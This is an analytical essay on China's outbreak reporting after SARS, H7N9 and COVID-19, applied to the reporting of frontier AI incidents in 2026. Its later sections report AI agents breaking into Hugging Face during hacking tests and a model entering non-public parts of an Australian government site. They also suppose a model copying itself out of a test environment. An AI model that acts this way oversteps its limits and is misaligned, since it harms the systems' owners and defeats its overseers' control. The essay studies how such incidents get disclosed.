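China rewrote its rules on disease reporting within about two years of SARS, and most of the changes addressed specific failures. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, in December 2019, officials told the public and WHO much sooner than they had in 2003. But hospitals did not use the online reporting system that the government had built for such an outbreak, and officials took three more weeks to admit that the virus was spreading between people.

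### Repairs to the reporting system

The State Council issued emergency regulations on 9 May 2003, during the epidemic. They covered clusters of illness with an unknown cause, so local officials could no longer argue that nobody had to report an unnamed disease. Hospitals had two hours to tell the county health authorities, and provinces had one hour to tell the ministry.

The legislature revised the infectious disease law in August 2004. As Wei and colleagues note, the revision added SARS and bird flu to the list of diseases that doctors had to report.

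The biggest change was an online system in which, from 2004, hospitals could enter cases that the Chinese CDC and the ministry saw immediately. Zhou (2024), in *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*, describes it as a way to overcome bureaucratic obstacles. According to Wei and colleagues, it cut the reporting delay from five days to four hours. Direct reporting also keeps bad news from being lost as each office passes on only part of it, but only if doctors can report without asking permission.

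WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. A government must now notify WHO of any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the cause, within 24 hours of assessing it. A government can put off this deadline by putting off its assessment. When WHO asks about an unofficial report, the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

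| Problem in 2003 | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pneumonia was not on the list of reportable diseases | The 2003 regulations covered illness of unknown cause, and the 2004 law listed SARS | The strictest control measures for a new disease still needed the State Council's approval |
| Reports passed through several offices | Hospitals could report online | Hospitals and local disease-control centres still answered to local authorities |
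| Army hospitals withheld their figures | The 2004 law required those that treated civilians to report | The army's health department still supervised them |
| Provinces could not announce an epidemic without the ministry's permission | The ministry had to publish information promptly | Provinces still needed permission during an outbreak |
| China had no duty to tell WHO about SARS | The 2005 regulations created one | WHO could not punish a government or enter a country uninvited |

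### Bird flu in 2013

H7N9, a strain of bird flu not previously known to infect people, appeared in eastern China in early 2013, and the first known patient fell ill in February. The Chinese CDC identified the virus on 29 March. Officials confirmed the first case on 30 March and then published details of the patient's medical history. Hospitals received guidance on infection control on 3 April, four days after the confirmation. In 2003, hospitals outside Guangdong had waited about three months for such guidance after experts investigated the first SARS cluster.

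Wei and colleagues write that China won worldwide praise for its speed and transparency. The praise seems fair for what officials did after they identified the virus. But the announcement came between four and eight weeks after the first patient fell ill, no faster than Wuhan's first announcement in 2019.

H7N9 was also easier to report honestly. Most patients had caught it from poultry and it spread little between people, so reporting a case did not mean admitting to an epidemic. China also had a strong influenza laboratory, and the 2005 regulations require governments to report every human case of a new type of influenza, so officials had little discretion. The National People's Congress had closed on 17 March, 12 days before the virus was identified, so its timing cannot explain the delay after that date. The response to H7N9 showed that the new system could work, but under fairly easy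 conditions.

### Wuhan's first reports

China seemed well prepared for another coronavirus. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) reports that in March 2019 Gao Fu, the head of the Chinese CDC, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. That July, the National Health Commission, which had taken over the work of the Ministry of Health, ran a national exercise on an imported infectious disease. Hubei held its own exercises before Wuhan hosted the World Military Games that autumn.

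*Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) dates the first known patient's illness to 8 December 2019. The biologist Michael Worobey has since argued for 11 December. By the end of the month, doctors in several hospitals had patients whose symptoms reminded them of SARS, and some doctors were wearing protective equipment.

On 29 December, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a provincial hospital, reported seven patients. Three of them belonged to one family and had no connection with the Huanan seafood market, where most of the other known patients had worked or shopped. The provincial health commission and the city sent a joint team to investigate. Nobody had entered the first cases in the online system, and Gao learned of the outbreak from social media on 30 December.

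According to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020), Feng Zijian, Gao's deputy, later said that the system was "not activated that expeditiously". Yang attributes the delay to the bureaucracy, which the technology bypassed but its users could not. A local disease-control centre answers to the local health commission, not to the Chinese CDC, and the authorities in Wuhan and Hubei tried to manage the outbreak themselves before involving Beijing.

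Wuhan and its hospitals also had reasons to keep the outbreak quiet. In the interview *Dali Yang* (Peaple, 2024), Yang says that the city was eager to build on the success of the Games and that hospitals did not want people to know their doctors might be infected. Officials had similar motives in 2003. These motives are plausible, but Yang infers them from the circumstances and from how the system usually works.

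### A definition that hid the spread

Investigators counted patients as cases only if they had been at the seafood market. They suspected the market from the start because SARS had come from animals sold for food. Some experts also feared that a wider definition would force them to test too many people during flu season.

The definition excluded patients who had caught the virus from relatives or colleagues, so the official cases seemed to show that it came only from the market. This made the theory almost impossible to disprove. Officials closed the market on 1 January 2020. If it had been the only source, new cases should soon have stopped, but hospitals kept admitting people with the same symptoms. Three days before the closure, Zhang had reported a family with no link to the market, which was evidence that the theory was wrong.

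Beijing's definition may have worked similarly in April 2003, when officials still called the city's cases "imported". The experts in Wuhan chose their definition in good faith, and Yang attributes part of the error to their assumptions about animal viruses. But political caution probably made the definition harder to change. According to Yang, one major hospital ran its own tests in early January 2020, concluded that the virus was spreading between people, and tried to tell the authorities.

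### Ai Fen, Li Wenliang and the laboratories

On 30 December, Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that mentioned a SARS coronavirus. She circled the words and sent a picture to another doctor. The picture reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who told former classmates in a private chat group that there were seven cases of SARS. He added that the type of coronavirus was still unknown.

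Ai later told the Chinese magazine *Renwu* that the hospital's disciplinary office had reprimanded her harshly on 2 January. Censors removed the interview soon after it appeared in March. On 3 January, police made Li sign a statement that he had spread untrue information. He later caught the virus and died on 7 February. The Critic's *How not to investigate the origins of Covid* quotes a rebuke to doctors that accused its target of ignoring the city's progress since the Games and called that person "a sinner affecting Wuhan's stability and unity".

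The police reprimand of Li was in one way worse than the known treatment of doctors in 2003, because he had only warned colleagues to be careful, while Jiang Yanyong had accused a minister in the foreign press. Anyone in Wuhan who heard about the case could conclude that even a private warning was dangerous.

Laboratories had better evidence than the doctors did. According to Yang, the authorities had several genetic sequences of the virus from laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing by about the turn of the year. On 3 January, the National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples and not to publish findings without permission. An official later said the order was about biosafety, which could explain the rule on samples but not the one on publishing.

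A team in Shanghai published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, about 11 days after the authorities had their own sequences. The equivalent delay for SARS was 29 days. The shorter delay mattered because laboratories abroad needed the sequence to develop tests.

### Three weeks in January

Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia on 31 December 2019 and said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people. WHO saw the notice the same day and asked China for information on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, although the regulations allowed only 24 hours for a first answer. This was still faster than in 2003, when WHO waited weeks for useful information.

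Wuhan then published no case figures between 5 and 11 January. The reported total stayed at 41 until the 17th, when the city reported new cases again. The city held its annual political meetings from 6 to 10 January, and the province held its own from about 11 to 17 January.

Yang says that local media always want bad news to disappear at this time of year, and that officials may have understood this without an explicit order. The timing is suspicious, and the resemblance to March 2003 is strong. But the narrow definition and a shortage of tests also kept the count down, and nobody has shown how much each factor contributed to the pause.

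Warnings came from outside Wuhan. Experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen recognized fairly early that the virus might spread between people. Thailand and Japan found infected travellers in mid-January, and experts from Hong Kong and Taiwan visited the city and asked pointed questions about particular cases.

National officials also expressed more concern in private than in public. The Associated Press reported that on 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The public did not get a comparable warning for another six days.

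On 19 January, local authorities said they had done a good job under the commission's leadership. The commission also praised its own work but said local authorities had the main responsibility. Yang thinks each was preparing to blame the other. The next day, Zhong Nanshan, the doctor who had challenged the official view of SARS in 2003, confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. The government made the disease reportable that day and closed off Wuhan on 23 January.

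### The government's account

In a June 2020 white paper, the government described the response as open and responsible. Li and colleagues largely agree and call China's performance "remarkable". Several of them worked in a laboratory attached to the National Health Commission, whose work they were judging. They acknowledge an "initial delay in response", which they link to poor coordination between hospitals and public health offices.

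Chinese leaders have admitted to some failures. In February 2020, Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, said that the response in some places had been confused, with policies changing within a day. He also said that he had given instructions about the outbreak at a Standing Committee meeting on 7 January. That claim counters the charge that he failed to act, but it also means that the top leaders knew about the outbreak 13 days before officials warned the public. Yang attributes the delay to information being held back in Wuhan, which led national experts to think that the outbreak was limited.

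In March 2020, a national investigation found that Wuhan police had wrongly reprimanded Li Wenliang, and the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised. Wang Hesheng, head of the national disease-control administration, told the legislature in October 2023 that the pandemic had exposed shortcomings in the law in areas including monitoring and early warning. As they had after SARS, officials blamed weak institutions and individual errors, and did not describe a cover-up.

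In a review of Yang's 2024 book *Wuhan*, Ran lists mistaken assumptions alongside the political and bureaucratic causes. Ran's explanation seems closer to the evidence than the official account, because the narrow definition was partly an honest mistake but the treatment of Ai and Li was not. The Critic goes further and takes the book to mean that the pandemic could probably have been prevented if Wuhan had acted differently in the last days of December. That is much harder to establish, since the virus had already been spreading for weeks. Yang's own claim in the interview is that openness would have reduced the spread, because people who remembered SARS would quickly have put on masks and taken other precautions.

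### How the delays compare

With the dates from Li and colleagues, the delays can be counted from the day the first known patient fell ill. Counting from the first official inquiry is fairer to the authorities, because they cannot report an outbreak before noticing it. That count starts with the experts' visit to Heyuan on 2 January 2003 for SARS and with Zhang's report on 29 December 2019 for COVID-19.

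| Step | SARS: days from first illness | SARS: days from first inquiry | COVID-19: days from first illness | COVID-19: days from Zhang's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public announcement | 86 | 39 | 23 | 2 |
| Official information to WHO | 87 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| National duty to report cases | At least 143 | At least 96 | 43 | 22 |
| Officials admit the real danger or scale | 155 | 108 | 43 | 22 |

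Officials took roughly three-quarters less time to admit how serious the outbreak was in Wuhan than they had during SARS. The new rules and the memory of SARS probably both helped. Much of the improvement came before the first announcement, a step that took two days in Wuhan. The 20 days between that announcement and the real warning were much more like 2003.

The remaining delay did great harm. People with COVID-19 can infect others before they have symptoms, and many never become ill enough to see a doctor, so an outbreak can grow a great deal in three weeks without filling the hospitals. SARS was easier to stop after a delay, because isolating people who were visibly ill prevented most infections.

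Several causes of the 2003 delay recurred in Wuhan: fear for the city's image, political meetings, pressure on doctors, control over laboratory findings, and officials at different levels who each held the other responsible. Other problems from 2003 did not recur. Scientists identified the virus within days, so they did not repeat the mistake of blaming chlamydia. There is no good evidence that army hospitals kept a large share of patients out of the count, or that hospitals drove patients around to hide them from WHO. National leaders also did not spend weeks after the first announcement defending a total that left out nine-tenths of the cases.

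### Who may announce an outbreak now

China began rewriting its laws again in 2020, but the main changes came only in 2025. Yang argues that leaders were preoccupied with "zero-COVID", the policy of stopping every outbreak, and that its emphasis on celebrating success left little room to examine the first weeks in Wuhan.

In January 2020, Wuhan's mayor said on television that a local government could release information only with authorisation. The revised infectious disease law, in force since 1 September 2025, requires local disease-control departments, from the county level up, to publish the name of the disease, where it is spreading, and the numbers of confirmed cases, suspected cases and deaths. The national department does this when an outbreak crosses provincial borders. The law no longer requires Beijing's permission to announce an outbreak within one province.

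Under rules issued in July 2025, disease-control centres can advise the public about health risks and recommend a formal warning, but the local government decides whether to issue one. A doctor or scientist who thinks the public is in danger therefore still depends on a local government that may not want to issue a warning.

The law also covers reporting by doctors:

- Hospitals must report a new or unexplained infectious disease online within two hours, and so must army hospitals that treat the public.
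- Nobody may interfere with a report.
- People who report a suspected outbreak are not liable if it turns out to be a false alarm.
- Local governments may take the strictest control measures against a new disease first and report to the level above at the same time.

The Public Health Emergency Response Law, in force since 1 November 2025, also allows local governments to bypass their immediate superiors when necessary. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) presents the law as the basis for a nationwide reporting system.

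These rules would have helped Zhang Jixian more than Li Wenliang, because they protect reports to the authorities and Li had written to his classmates. Both laws also allow fines of up to 1,000 yuan for individuals who deliberately invent or spread false information about an outbreak. Li invented nothing, but he at first called the disease SARS, and a hostile police officer could still treat such a mistake as a rumour. The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law could also put someone in Li's position at risk. It added a category of "work secrets" for information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked, which could cover a hospital's unpublished figures.

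New sources of information may do more than the penalties. Surveillance rules issued in December 2025 cover fever clinics and diseases of unknown cause and, according to Yang, also online medicine sales and public discussion. Sales data of this kind would have shown the panic buying in Heyuan in January 2003. Such information makes an outbreak harder for local officials to hide. But someone still has to act on it, and local governments remain in charge of the early response.

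Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled Wuhan, particularly after the first weeks. He is less confident about the beginning, when the facts are uncertain and reporting bad news can still damage a career. NPC Observer's *April 2025* (2025) points out that the revised law also penalises people who do not comply with control measures, so it strengthens the state's power over the public as well as its duty to inform people.

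International rules have changed less. WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and promised more help for poorer countries. They kept the 24-hour deadline, which still starts only once a government has made its own assessment. WHO also still needs a government's permission to send a team, as it did when it asked to visit Guangdong in February 2003.

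## What the episode predicts about a frontier AI incident

A frontier artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI systems does harm or comes close to it, in testing or in use. The health regulations that WHO's members revised after SARS would apply if somebody started an outbreak with the help of such a system, but neither they nor any comparable treaty would apply if the system broke into a foreign government's computers. SARS is useful for thinking about both kinds of incident because the record shows in unusual detail who knew what, and when.

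### Who knew first in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. The agents belonged to the American company OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its agents until 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

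The other OpenAI case came out much more slowly. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records. OpenAI reportedly learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out and at least 72 days after the intrusion. Guangdong went public 22 days after the ministry's experts arrived. OpenAI may have spent the time establishing which files the model had opened, so the delay was not necessarily concealment.

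A third case involved the American military. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN story about an intelligence analyst who used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The analyst's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to intercept the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. CNN published the story months later, on 18 September, citing four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

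All three cases are American, but that is weak evidence that Chinese developers have fewer incidents, because their incidents may be less likely to come to light. In April 2003, official figures made Beijing look much safer than Toronto because China was concealing cases.

### What companies have to report

China has more rules for a frontier AI incident than it had for a new pneumonia in 2002. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, covers AI security. Cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four hours. A national AI safety framework also discusses loss of control, but it is guidance rather than law.

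More recently, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required controls on models' behaviour, traceable models, security tests and safeguards against loss of control. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an essay published after the September summit between the American and Chinese presidents, Lee and Hedlin point out that China still has no central body that specialises in AI safety, and that the internet regulator shares oversight with the ministries of industry and of science, the state planning commission and others. They argue that judging the risk of a frontier model would require all of these bodies to coordinate with each other and with the security services. The health ministry had the same coordination problem in 2003.

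The cybersecurity deadlines also seem to leave a gap like the one for atypical pneumonia, because they were written for attacks, leaks and network failures. Suppose a Chinese model tried to copy itself out of a laboratory's test environment and engineers stopped it. Nobody had attacked the network and no data had leaked, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report. That argument might be wrong, but a manager could use it to delay reporting.

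American companies have even fewer duties. No federal law specifically requires them to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin, although some states have passed reporting laws. Two federal bills have stalled. A voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadline for reporting to regulators. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, it does give the companies until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for controls meant to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly.

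Neither government is well placed to verify what it is told. The American agency that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million, or about $250,000 for each of the 59 notable models that American developers released last year. Britain's equivalent has almost $90 million, and Britain released one notable model.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced this on 24 September, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. At a summit in Washington that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to the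 term, but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

Huxiu suggests, based on the timing, that CNN's story about the cargo ship prompted the channel. CNN published the story two days before the trade talks and eight days before the two governments released their statements. Neither government has linked the story to the channel, and officials must have planned the summit well before it appeared.

Later statements added little detail. On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes, nobody had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents should be reported, or what should happen after an alert. Huxiu reports that the two sides also disagreed about who should decide what counts as a serious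 threat to national security, and that China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

The reporting threshold matters because AI incidents are already common. According to Huxiu, the British research group CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI systems getting out of control in July alone, about ten a day. Officials on both sides would soon ignore a channel that carried all of them. If it carried only disasters, they would have no practice using it when one came.

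Some Chinese commentators want firm rules for reporting AI incidents. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to Chinese state media, says China and the United States should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens when one side fails to report. It argues that without reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. Such an agreement would go further than the health regulations, which have no penalty for failing to report.

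Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. No outcome seems to have been published by early December.

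According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, and worries that one side could mistake an AI accident for an attack. The comparison is helpful on that point, but a Cold War leader usually knew what his own forces had done, whereas OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to establish that its agents were responsible. SARS is the better guide to what happens when leaders don't know what has happened on their own side. Even if Premier Wen Jiabao had had a direct line to every capital on 2 April 2003, he would still have passed on the health ministry's false assurance.

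### What would keep an incident quiet

Bad news about an AI system would also have to pass from an engineer to a team leader, the company's executives and a regulator before it reached the central government, and each of them might have a reason to withhold it. Providers of public AI services in China have to register them with the authorities, so a company that reports an incident may be reporting it to the body that can withdraw its permission to operate. Officials in the company's home city may also want to protect a successful local firm.

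An epidemic produces many reports, so at least one is likely to reach senior leaders, whereas an incident in a single AI laboratory may produce only one. However, private executives are not party officials, and a founder who controls his company may fear an incident less than a mayor feared SARS.

Secrecy would be easier to justify after an AI incident than it was in 2003. Guangdong's advice on isolating patients would have helped every hospital that received it and harmed nobody, whereas an exact account of how an agent broke out of its test environment could help someone cause another escape on purpose. Companies and governments therefore have good reasons to send some details only to people who can use them for defence. Mediafax reports that the White House recently reaffirmed its view that some companies' discoveries in cryptography pose no immediate, general threat to security. That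 may well be right, but outsiders could test it only by seeing the discoveries, and publishing a way to break codes would be reckless. An official who simply wanted to avoid embarrassment could make the same argument for secrecy.

Political dates would probably matter too, though SARS gives only moderate support for this. The National People's Congress still meets every March, and the next party congress is due in autumn 2027. Summits between Trump and Xi added more dates in May, September and November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expected to meet again in December, with a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. An official who wanted to wait until after an important meeting would have had one coming up for most of that autumn. But a government that has just announced an incident channel would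 be embarrassed if its partner learned of an incident from the news.

The economic motive for concealment should be stronger than it was for SARS, because the AI company that decides whether to report an incident would itself lose customers. Huxiu reports that Chinese models were handling 61.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a week on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. That was about three times as many as American models handled. These customers can move to a competitor within a day, whereas a foreign buyer who missed the Guangzhou trade fair often kept ordering from the same factory.

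Rivalry between the two countries discourages admitting an accident in a way that had no close equivalent in 2003. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, which means that it would win about 55% of comparisons. With a lead that small, a company that paused its work after admitting to an accident could quickly fall behind. Beijing might also fear that Washington would use an admission to justify new restrictions. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States limited remote access to some advanced chips. American companies similarly worry about how their competitors and regulators would use an admission.

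### How it would come out

Jiang Yanyong's disclosure worked partly because reporters and WHO could check it. If an engineer revealed an incident at a Chinese AI laboratory, outsiders might not be able to check the claim. The evidence would mostly be logs and a model on a few servers, and the company could delete the logs or retrain the model.

Fewer people would also know about an AI incident than knew about SARS. By April 2003, thousands of hospital staff, relatives and drivers in Beijing had seen some sign of the outbreak. Perhaps a few dozen people at a company would understand an incident in a test, and most would depend on the company for their careers, whereas Jiang no longer depended on his hospital for his. The American cargo ship story shows that people may still talk, but it took months for four sources to make that event public, even though aircraft had already been launched because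 of it.

Good records can survive when a company chooses to keep them. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the time of the Hugging Face attack. A record like that would have helped people investigating SARS, but investigators of the attack presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to see it. Outsiders have a better chance of investigating models that anyone can download, such as those several Chinese companies publish, because they can try to reproduce the dangerous behaviour themselves.

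An incident is most likely to be exposed by a victim. Hugging Face had every reason to announce that it had been attacked, and OpenAI had no authority over it. In the decision rule for hiding cases, a victim outside the company raises the chance of exposure, whatever penalties the company's government sets. But a victim may not know it has been attacked. The Australian authorities probably had not noticed the June intrusion, since OpenAI told them about it in September.

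No international body could do in an AI incident what WHO did in 2003 with its Beijing office, trusted experts and travel advisories. Foreign governments could block a Chinese model or warn companies against using it, but if Washington did so, Beijing would have good reason to see it as competition. A neutral body's finding would be harder to dismiss, which is why WHO's press conference on 16 April 2003 mattered so much.

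The value of a warning depends on how fast the incident unfolds. The SARS epidemic grew over weeks, so even a late warning could prevent many infections. The Hugging Face attack lasted no more than three days and had ended before anyone announced it. A warning after an attack like that helps mainly by preventing the next one, for example at another company that uses the same model or has the same weakness. If an attack were still spreading, a rule like the one in the health regulations, which allows 24 hours after an assessment to report, could be far too slow.

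A government may also need to disclose an AI incident to avoid retaliation, which was not a concern with SARS. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes LaRoche's warning that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. A government whose company had caused the intrusion could find silence more dangerous than the embarrassment of admitting it, provided it knew what had happened. This reason is strongest for incidents that a foreign victim has already noticed, and it gives little incentive to disclose accidents that stay inside a laboratory.

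### Five conditional predictions

The SARS record supports some predictions about what would happen after an incident at a Chinese developer, though none about how likely one is.

| If | Expect | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous event stays inside a developer's own tests | The public learns weeks or months later, through a leak or a foreign report, or never | Chinese developers regularly publish such events within days, without outside prompting |
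| Damage reaches a foreign company or government that notices it | The victim announces it first, and the first official Chinese statement plays down the scale or disputes the origin | Beijing warns the victim before the victim goes public |
| The event happens just before a party congress, a National People's Congress session or a summit | Disclosure takes longer than for similar events at other times | Delays are about equal across a dozen or more comparable cases |
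| Central leaders order full reporting and punish concealment more than accidents | The number of reported incidents jumps within weeks, and many of them are old | The number hardly changes, or almost all the new reports concern new events |
| The US-China channel has no agreed threshold or deadline | The first serious alert concerns something the other side already knows about | An early alert reveals an event that the other side could not have detected |

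The prediction about foreign victims is the safest, because it depends least on how Chinese officials behave. The prediction about events inside a laboratory may be right but hard to confirm, because nobody can date an incident that stays secret. Researchers could test it only after a leak, a court case or an official inquiry showed when the company first knew.

The prediction about political dates is the weakest. It rests on about three weeks in 2003, the pause in Wuhan's case figures in January 2020, and a study of coal mines, where officials could order less mining. A company could likewise postpone a risky test until after a congress, so there might be fewer incidents to hide around those dates.

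A jump in reported AI incidents after a central order would be easy to misread. Beijing's official SARS total rose sharply on 20 April 2003 while the epidemic was slowing. Foreign governments that treated a similar jump as a sudden loss of control would be punishing a country for its first honest figures, as the travel advisory for Beijing seemed to do.

### How far one case can go

SARS is a single episode, and the other new diseases add little statistical weight. Suppose that SARS, H7N9 bird flu and COVID-19 were comparable trials, and that officials withheld important information in two of the three. A standard rule for estimating a chance from few trials (add one to the successes and two to the trials) puts the chance of withholding at 3/5, or 60%. But the data would fit a true chance anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The real uncertainty is larger, because all three were respiratory diseases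 and a frontier AI incident would be a different kind of event.

The record of 2003 is more useful for identifying where information can stop than for estimating how often it will. Most of those points also exist outside China. OpenAI has no cadre evaluation or propaganda bureau, yet it took at least ten days to tell Australia about an intrusion it had discovered. The Pentagon would not discuss a mistake that could have led American forces to board a Chinese ship by force. China differed in 2003 because so few people outside the hierarchy could check an official's figures and publish what they found. This difference may be smaller with AI, because American companies also hold most of the evidence about their own systems, and no American agency has the staff or the legal right to examine all of it.
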